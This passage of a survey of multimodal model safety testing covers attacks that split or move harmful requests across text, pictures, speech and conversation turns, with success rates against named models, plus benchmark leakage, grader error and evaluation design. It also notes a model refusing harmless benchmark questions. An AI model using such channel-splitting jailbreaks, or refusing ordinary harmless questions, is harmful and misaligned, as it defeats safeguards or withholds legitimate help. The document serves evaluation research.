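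Some models' published scores don't match their published rates. For example, the average rates for Gemini 3 Pro with three channels give a score of about 0.64, but the paper lists 0.75. The rates in the table are therefore the better guide.

Going from one channel to two adds a channel but also splits the request, with the harmful phrase in one place and the instruction in another. Going from two to three is a cleaner test of an extra channel, because the phrase is already outside the text and simply appears twice. That step added 2 to 3 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni, about 8 for Gemini 3 Pro and 13 for MiniCPM-o 2.6.

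Four models had their worst result on requests that used only two channels. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave harmful answers to 50.8% of the requests that paired text with noisy speech, well above its average for three channels.

#### Repairing one of the models

Pan and colleagues then retrained MiniCPM-o 2.6 on VLGuard, the set of image requests that made LLaVA stricter. When a picture contained the harmful phrase as printed text, the rate of harmful answers fell from 62.3% to 13.6%. When the phrase was spoken, it fell from 49.8% to 16.9%, although VLGuard contains no audio. With picture and speech together, it fell from 61.3% to 25.2%.

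Safety training on pictures therefore carried over quite well to sound, but less well to inputs that combined pictures, sound and text. Converting the training examples into the same channels as the test helped slightly more. Even then, the improvement was smallest for the combined inputs, which suggests that they are harder for the model and not merely unfamiliar.

#### Judging a scene

*MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether omni models can tell if a situation is dangerous. Each of its 1,196 scenarios consists of a picture, a sound and a line of text. The scenarios come in pairs, one safe and one unsafe, that differ in only one or two details. The best models, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were right about 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

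Gemini did well on physical danger but badly on possible crimes, where it labeled 73.3% of the unsafe scenes and 67.4% of the safe ones as unsafe. The researchers found that models often based their answers on a single worrying detail despite evidence that it was harmless. A filter with this flaw would block many ordinary videos.

When Luong and colleagues replaced the pictures with written descriptions, the models they tested became clearly more accurate. Replacing the sounds with descriptions helped the larger models slightly and made the smaller ones worse. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in extracting the relevant details from the pictures. All the pictures and sounds were AI-generated, though, and some details may be clearer in real recordings.

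### Switching channels during a conversation

An attacker could also spread a request over several turns, typing one message, speaking the next and sending the third as a picture. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried this on six models with 200 harmful goals, using *MUSE*, a platform for such tests. One kind of attack moved gradually from harmless questions to harmful ones, and the other applied pressure from the start. Each attack had up to ten turns, which were either all typed or switched between channels.

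Switching did not help the attacker. The share of gradual attacks that ended in full compliance was 28.5% with typed messages and 24.0% with switching. For pressure attacks, the shares were 27.5% and 24.1%. None of the 24 separate comparisons showed a reliable advantage for switching. The clearest effect was for GPT-4o, where the share for pressure attacks fell from 27% to 16%.

The model that wrote the attacks mattered far more. On a smaller set of 50 goals, replacing GPT-4o with DeepSeek-V3 as the attacker raised the success rate of gradual typed attacks from 25% to 69%. On the full set, repeatedly rewording a typed request succeeded 74.8% of the time. These rates may be too high, because human reviewers agreed with only 58% of the automated judge's verdicts of full compliance, but the same judge graded the attacks with and without switching.

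Wang and colleagues also sent each goal as a single direct request in every channel the model accepts. The table shows how often the models refused.

| Model | Text | Image | Speech | Video with speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93% | 96% | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 71% | not tested | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92% | 96% | 95% | 92% |
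| Qwen2.5-Omni | 99% | 96% | 99% | 92% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 97% | 97% | 95% | 94% |

GPT-4o never fully complied with a request in an image, so its 71% is less alarming than it looks. Wang and colleagues did not count its empty or unusable replies as refusals.

### Does each added channel make a model less safe?

Omni-SafetyBench suggests that dividing a request among channels usually makes models less likely to refuse it, while MUSE suggests that it makes little difference. Both tested Gemini 3 Flash. In MUSE, the model refused 92% of requests both in text and in video with speech. In Omni-SafetyBench, its explicit refusals fell from 77.6% with one channel to 43.9% with three.

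The most likely reason is that MUSE moves a whole request into another channel, by printing it as an image or reading it aloud, while Omni-SafetyBench splits it among channels. A model that reads and listens well may recognise a complete request in any form but miss one it has to put together. Unlike Omni-SafetyBench, MUSE counts evasive answers as refusals, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

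Other benchmarks also show no consistent difference in risk between text and visual input. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) gave vision-language models requests that combined a picture with text. Attacks succeeded 47.2% of the time when the harmful content was in the text and 32.3% when it was in the picture, the reverse of what Liu and colleagues had found with video. In tests by Ford and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 were about equally vulnerable with and without an image.

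*Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026), however, compared 16 models and reported that safety declined in unified models, which can generate images as well as interpret them. Adding a channel can therefore make a model less safe, but the newer results don't show that it always does. How a request is divided, and whether safety training covered that division, seem to matter more than the number of channels.

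### A camera that stays on

These benchmarks use finished pictures and clips. A live camera creates problems that they don't measure.

Users choose each photograph they upload, but they have less control over what a live camera records. Someone who walks through a station with the camera on may send an AI company the faces of hundreds of strangers and the contents of their phone screens, without giving them a chance to refuse. Training a model not to name people, as OpenAI did with GPT-4V, helps stop users from identifying bystanders but does nothing about the footage a company stores. Users may also reveal their own private information if they forget that the camera is on and leave a bank letter on the table.

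Continuous video makes even rare errors frequent. At one frame per second, an hour contains 3,600 frames. If a filter wrongly flags one harmless frame in 1,000, it will raise

3,600 × 0.001 = 3.6 false alarms an hour

The alarms would tend to come in clusters because neighbouring frames look alike, but many users would still switch off an assistant that kept interrupting them. A less sensitive filter would raise fewer alarms but miss more harmful content.

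The filter also has very little time. It needs at least two frames to tell whether the man with the wallet is giving or stealing, so at one frame per second it must wait a second before it can start. A system that answers as quickly as GPT-4o's voice mode must either pause before it speaks or start an answer it hasn't fully checked. Sampling more often would shorten the wait but multiply the tokens and the cost.

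Delay can make a correct answer dangerous. A car at 50 kilometres an hour travels about 14 metres between frames taken a second apart. If a blind user asks whether the road is clear, a car that was out of view in the last frame may be close by the time the assistant says yes.

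## 2023 to 2026: how safety tests were rebuilt for each channel

A safety test for a text model needs only typed requests and typed answers. An omni model may take in text, images, sound and video in any combination, and answer in text, sound, images or several of these at once. Since at least one kind of input and one kind of output must be present, the number of pairings is

inputs: 2^4 − 1 = 15

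outputs: 2^3 − 1 = 7

pairings: 15 × 7 = 105

Adding video output would raise the total from 105 pairings to 225, and testing different languages, accents and long conversations would multiply the number again. Without video output, 500 requests for each of the 105 pairings would produce 52,500 answers. Grading them at one minute each would take one person 875 hours for one version of one model.

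Testers have therefore taken shortcuts, converting existing text tests into other channels and having language models grade the answers. Even so, large benchmarks leave gaps. Omni-SafetyBench, by Pan and colleagues, has 24 versions of every request but covers only nine of the 15 input combinations. Whenever it combines channels, one of them is typed text, so it has no case of someone pointing a camera at an object and asking about it aloud.

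### Text tests read aloud

In 2024, OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's refusals carried over from text to speech. It used a speech generator to read existing text tests aloud, then scored transcripts of the model's answers. The typed and spoken requests had the same wording, so a difference in refusals was probably due to the channel rather than the subject.

OpenAI named three weaknesses in this method. One is that the speech generator can misread the text. Equations, code and text that relies on spacing or symbols are hard to read aloud, so OpenAI avoided such tests or reworked them first. Even on the remaining tests, GPT-4o could fail because the speech generator had made a mistake.

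Another weakness is that generated voices may not represent users. OpenAI's check of 27 English voices covered accents, but not tone of voice, background noise or people talking over each other.

Finally, a transcript omits sounds in the answer, such as background noise, sound effects or a change of voice. Suppose a user mentions that her dog has died, and the assistant answers "I'm so sorry" in a mocking tone. A grader with only the transcript would give the answer full marks. OpenAI used a separate classifier to detect when the model spoke in the wrong voice, but that classifier doesn't judge tone.

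Later researchers checked their recordings more carefully, but this introduced a different bias. Feng and colleagues ran a speech recogniser on the recordings for their audio attacks and regenerated any that it transcribed too inaccurately. When Pan and colleagues added noise to speech, a recogniser's transcript matched the original for 95.2% of recordings. They then adjusted the noise until all of them matched. These checks are reasonable because a request that nobody can understand is useless as a test. But they leave out speech that a recogniser can't follow, which is where a transcript filter is most likely to fail.

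### Recordings from users

For GPT-Live in 2026, OpenAI used recordings from consenting users alongside generated speech. Before using a recording, it checked that the user's permission was still valid and removed personal details. It based the generated requests on its safety policies.

The generated requests can cover dangers too rare to appear in a sample of recordings, but they can't show how people actually raise such problems.

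The recordings are closer to real use, but people may be least willing to share their most sensitive conversations, and removing personal details could make a privacy test easier. OpenAI writes that its monitoring lets it measure how often problems occur in normal use, but the GPT-Live card gives no such figure.

It is also unclear whether the model received the users' recordings or only transcripts of them. OpenAI describes transcribing the audio, generating the model's response and then evaluating it. For the generated set, it states that the model received audio. If the model received only transcripts of the users' recordings, that test has the content of real conversations but not the sobs, noise and hesitation that a speech generator leaves out.

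### When the typed question reveals the harm

Many early image tests had a simpler flaw. If a picture shows a pile of forged passports and the typed question asks how to forge a passport, a model can refuse without processing the picture at all. *VLSBench* calls this visual safety information leakage. Let J be a judge that labels an input safe or unsafe, T the text and I the image. A test case leaks if

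J(T, I) = J(T) = unsafe

The researchers measured leakage in four benchmarks. They had Llama Guard 3 Vision, a safety classifier from Meta, judge each question with and without its picture, then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o. The table gives the share of cases that each judge labelled unsafe with the picture, followed by the share it labelled unsafe both with and without the picture.

| Benchmark | Llama Guard 3 Vision | GPT-4o |
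|---|---|---|
| SafeBench | 54.8%, 54.4% | 75.2%, 70.2% |
| JailbreakV | 65.4%, 65.0% | 89.6%, 86.1% |
| HarmBench (image part) | 30.9%, 30.0% | 56.4%, 52.0% |
| VLSafe | 91.4%, 91.1% | 99.6%, 99.6% |

With Llama Guard as the judge, the picture made a difference of less than one percentage point in every benchmark. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a judge that ignored pictures would show no difference either. In a later check by the same researchers, Llama Guard 3 Vision recognised only 5 of 100 unsafe answers to questions whose danger lay in the picture. The GPT-4o results are more convincing, and show a difference of up to 5 points, so most of the unsafe cases leaked, though not quite all.

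SafeBench comes from the FigStep project. FigStep's attack kept the typed message harmless, but in the SafeBench examples that *VLSBench* shows, the typed question repeats the harmful words in the picture. The finding therefore applies to those pairs of questions and pictures, not to FigStep's attack.

#### What leakage hid

Leakage explained a 2024 result in which safety training on text alone seemed to protect vision-language models as well as training on pictures did. *VLSBench* tested this by training one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B on 2,000 harmful typed questions with safe answers and 1,000 harmless questions, and another on VLGuard, the set of image requests paired with refusals. It then tested both on three of the leaky benchmarks and on its own benchmark of 2,241 new cases without leakage. The table gives the share of safe answers.

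| Benchmark | No safety training | Trained on text | Trained on VLGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailbreakV | 51.1% | 95.8% | 81.9% |
| SafeBench | 50.6% | 96.4% | 99.2% |
| VLSafe | 25.3% | 99.6% | 96.0% |
| VLSBench | 6.6% | 14.0% | 21.3% |

The text-trained model seemed almost perfectly safe on the leaky benchmarks, but 86% of its answers were unsafe on VLSBench, which avoids leakage. Training on pictures did better there but still left nearly four in five answers unsafe.

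The result depends on the model. Training on text raised Qwen2-VL-7B's score on VLSBench from 13.8% to 67.4%, not far below the 78.4% it reached with VLGuard. Text training can carry over to images in a more capable model, but leakage had made this transfer look more reliable than it is.

To make the new cases in VLSBench, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite harmful questions until the text looked harmless, and paired them with generated or existing pictures. They removed pairs that were safe in combination, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. VLSBench therefore needs a companion test with harmless requests. Among the models tested, which are now old, GPT-4o answered safely 21.4% of the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro 49.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 94.7%.

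### Language models as graders

Pan and colleagues compare six multimodal safety benchmarks, including their own. Only FigStep relied on people to grade the answers, while the others used language models. Researchers usually check a language model's grading by having people label a sample of the same answers. For the audio defence SARSteer, people labelled 500 answers.

| | Grader: safe | Grader: unsafe |
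|---|---|---|
| **People: safe** | 271 | 43 |
| **People: unsafe** | 3 | 183 |

The grader agreed with people on 454 answers, or 90.8%. Raw agreement can mislead, because if 95% of answers are safe, a grader that labels everything safe is right 95% of the time. Researchers therefore report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, then

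κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.908 − 0.512) / (1 − 0.512) ≈ 0.81

Feng and colleagues found a kappa of 0.86 for their grader's verdicts on harmful requests and 0.81 for its verdicts on refusals of harmless ones. Both values indicate good agreement, since 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

#### Safe models suffer most from false alarms

The grader's errors were lopsided, with 43 false alarms and only three misses. *SARSteer* concludes that its reported attack success rates are upper bounds on the true ones. How much too high they are depends on how safe the model is. If the same error rates held elsewhere, the grader would report

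reported rate = true rate × 183/186 + (1 − true rate) × 43/314

For a model that gives harmful answers 60% of the time, this comes to 65%, which is close to the true rate. For a model with a true rate of 2%, false alarms raise the measured rate to 15%, more than seven times the true rate. As commercial models get safer, a grader that was good enough in 2024 can become the main source of the reported failures.

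*Structured Visual Narratives Undermine Safety Alignment in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that automated graders were unreliable when judging answers to harmless prompts. The graders flagged 352 of 1,435 answers from twenty models as harmful, about 7.8 times as many as people did, which implies that people flagged about 45. The graders also missed 42% of the answers that people considered harmful, so only about 26 of their 352 flags were right. They tended to flag harmless answers containing sensitive words and to miss harmful ones that read like neutral information.

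Some graders' average scores come very close to people's. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), which tests conversations about pictures, the grader gave GPT-4.1 average safety scores of 2.77 and 3.01 in two kinds of scenario, and people gave it 2.81 and 3.00. But the check covered only 50 answers, and averages can match even when individual scores don't, because scores that are too high can cancel out scores that are too low.

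#### Attacks that fool the grader

Jailbreaks can produce odd, garbled answers unlike those used to check a grader. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people label 6,642 answers from four text models, most of them under attack. On average, four existing safety graders did only slightly better than guessing. The study included only answers that another grader had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. The result therefore applies to difficult cases rather than graders' overall accuracy, but flagged answers are the ones that studies count as successful attacks.

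Repeated attempts make the problem worse. Suppose that a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers and that its errors are independent. An attack that never works but gets 20 tries will still appear to succeed

1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 18%

of the time, and one with 100 tries will appear to succeed 63% of the time. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that a text attack with up to 10,000 tries benefited greatly from such errors. They may also have contributed to the 45.8% that Feng and colleagues measured for varied delivery, since that attack had 20 tries per request. Feng and colleagues compared their grader with people on 20 answers for each combination of attack and defence, too few to reveal an error rate of 1%.

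#### A grader needs to see the picture

Graders built for text can fail completely on requests where the danger is in a picture. *VLSBench* compared three graders on 100 safe and 100 unsafe answers that people had selected. Llama Guard 3, which processes only text, correctly labelled 84 of the safe answers and none of the unsafe ones. GPT-4o, given the picture and instructions written for this task, correctly labelled 91 of the safe answers and 84 of the unsafe ones. Scoring a spoken answer from its transcript has the same weakness.

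An automated grader can also judge one model more harshly than another. People rated 78% of 200 answers from Llama 3.2 Vision unsafe, and 77% of 200 answers from GPT-4o. The automated grader, which was GPT-4o itself, rated 75% and 81.5% unsafe, which made GPT-4o look clearly worse. In this sample, then, the grader wasn't biased in its own favour.

#### What counts as a success

Studies also define harmful answers differently. Suppose someone asks how to get into a neighbour's locked shed, and the model warns that this may be illegal but adds some vague advice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* counts partial compliance as harmful, even if the advice wouldn't work. Feng and colleagues told their grader to count vague information as safe, and *VLSBench* counts an answer as safe if it recognises the risk and gives a suitable warning. The first study could therefore count this answer as a successful attack,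 while the other two count it as a failed one.

Even with the same definition, the choice of grader can change the result by more than the differences between many models. Wang and colleagues, who built the test platform MUSE, had GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 grade the same 190 answers with the same instructions. GPT-4o rated 12.1% of them as fully compliant, and GPT-5.2 rated 4.7% that way. In all 14 disagreements about full compliance, GPT-4o gave that rating and GPT-5.2 did not. The researchers chose GPT-5.2 as the grader because it was stricter about full compliance, and because GPT-4o was also writing the attacks and was itself being tested.

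Pan and colleagues used five language models from different companies as graders and sent every three-to-two split to people. A panel should reduce the effect of individual graders' quirks, but it can't correct an error that most of them share. Attack success rates from different studies are only roughly comparable unless the studies used the same grader and definition of success.

### Mistaking inability for safety

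A model that can't read a harmful request can't comply with it. In a test that counts only harmful answers, this looks the same as a refusal. The measured rate is a product:

harmful answers = share of requests understood × harmful share of those

Suppose a model understands half of the harmful requests in a set of pictures and complies with 20% of those, so that 10% of its answers are harmful. The developer then improves both its vision and its refusals, and the new version understands 95% of the requests and complies with 15% of those. Its rate of harmful answers rises to about 14%. The new version is better at refusing but more dangerous, because it understands more of the harmful requests. The developer could not have predicted this from a high safety score for the old version.

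*VLSBench* includes an experiment that shows how a model's inability to answer can raise its safety score. On 200 of the benchmark's cases, Qwen2-VL-7B answered safely 16.0% of the time with the picture. When the researchers removed the picture and left only the harmless-looking question, that share rose to 29.5%, and explicit refusals rose from 1.0% to 19.5%. The researchers don't explain the increases, but many of these refusals may mean only that the model couldn't answer a question about a picture it didn't have. InternVL2.5-8B also refused more often without the picture, though its total share of safe answers fell.

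Pan and colleagues separate the two causes by scoring safety only on inputs that the model could describe correctly. This is a clear improvement, but each model is then scored on a different set of requests. A model with poor vision may be scored mostly on the clearest pictures, where the harm is easiest to recognise. It may also describe a picture correctly when asked one question and misread it when asked the next.

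#### How uneven perception still is

Frontier models of late 2026 still make such mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. The most common errors were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects.

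The 73% depends partly on the choice of questions, since more than half came with a picture and the researchers kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel got wrong. A language model assigned the causes, though a second one put the share at 72%. A direct comparison of text and pictures is better evidence. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four close variants and estimated how often a model would answer all four correctly four times in a row. The estimates for the nine best models were 83% to 97% for the text sets and 64% to 89% for the sets with pictures. The drop from text to pictures was 8 percentage points for GPT-6.2 Astra and 46 for Claude Fable 5.1.

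Reasoning for longer helped much less with pictures than with math and symbols. It raised the score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and symbolic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks.

In *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of 2,876 questions in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, added later, came first in 11 of the 21 abilities tested but was behind Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-Max at perceiving colour.

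Both benchmarks show that a safety test with pictures should check what the model perceived, and do so more than once. On average, about half of the unreliability that Kelly and colleagues measured came from questions that a model answered correctly in some runs and wrongly in others. If a model misreads a harmful picture the one time a developer tests it, an attacker may only need to send the picture again. Neither benchmark tests safety, so they don't show that poor vision currently prevents harmful answers.

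Evaluators can also mistake a refusal for inability. Claude Opus 5.5 refused 1.6% of the time in *Humanity's First Exam*, although the questions were harmless. Kelly and colleagues counted these refusals as failures, which lowered the model's reliability score from 67.4% to 63.0%.

### What developers publish for each channel

OpenAI's recent cards for speech and images both divide their results by type of harm. The GPT-Live card gives the share of safe answers for each category and set of requests when the voice model works with the model that handles harder questions. The Images 2.5 card covers tests of the whole system, including its filters, and sorts the results into safe pictures, blocked pictures and unsafe pictures that would have reached the user. Both use deliberately difficult requests, but the requests and measures differ, so the figures can't show whether ChatGPT is safer in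 speech or in pictures.

Dividing pictures into three outcomes is more informative than a single safety score because it separates what the model does from what the filters catch. The image card also reports which of 60 comparisons with the previous model show a statistically significant difference. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would appear significant by chance, and OpenAI did not correct for this. Twelve were significant, mostly because the new models produced more safe pictures and so left fewer for the filters to block. None of the twelve concerned unsafe pictures that reached the user. OpenAI also warns that its automated labels may contain errors and that the results apply only to one fixed set of hostile prompts.

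Anthropic's cards for Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 report results on planted instructions separately for each setting where the agent works, such as a browser, a coding environment or a graphical screen. This helps a company decide where to deploy an agent, but the browser results still don't separate screenshots from page text.

Gray Swan's benchmark makes it much easier to compare companies on planted instructions because it runs the same attacks on models from several developers. Product limits have made such comparisons harder for requests divided among channels. The four closed models in Pan and colleagues' Omni-SafetyBench were all versions of Gemini, because only Google's developer interface accepted sound, text and pictures or video in one request.
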